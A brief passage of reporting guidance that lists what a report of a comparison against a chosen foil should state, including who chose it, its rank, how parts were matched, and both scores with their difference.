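For a comparison, the report should also state who chose the foil and why, where it ranked, and how the method matched the foil's parts to the result's. It should give both scores as well as their difference, because a lead of 0.01 means something different between two excellent matches than between two poor ones.
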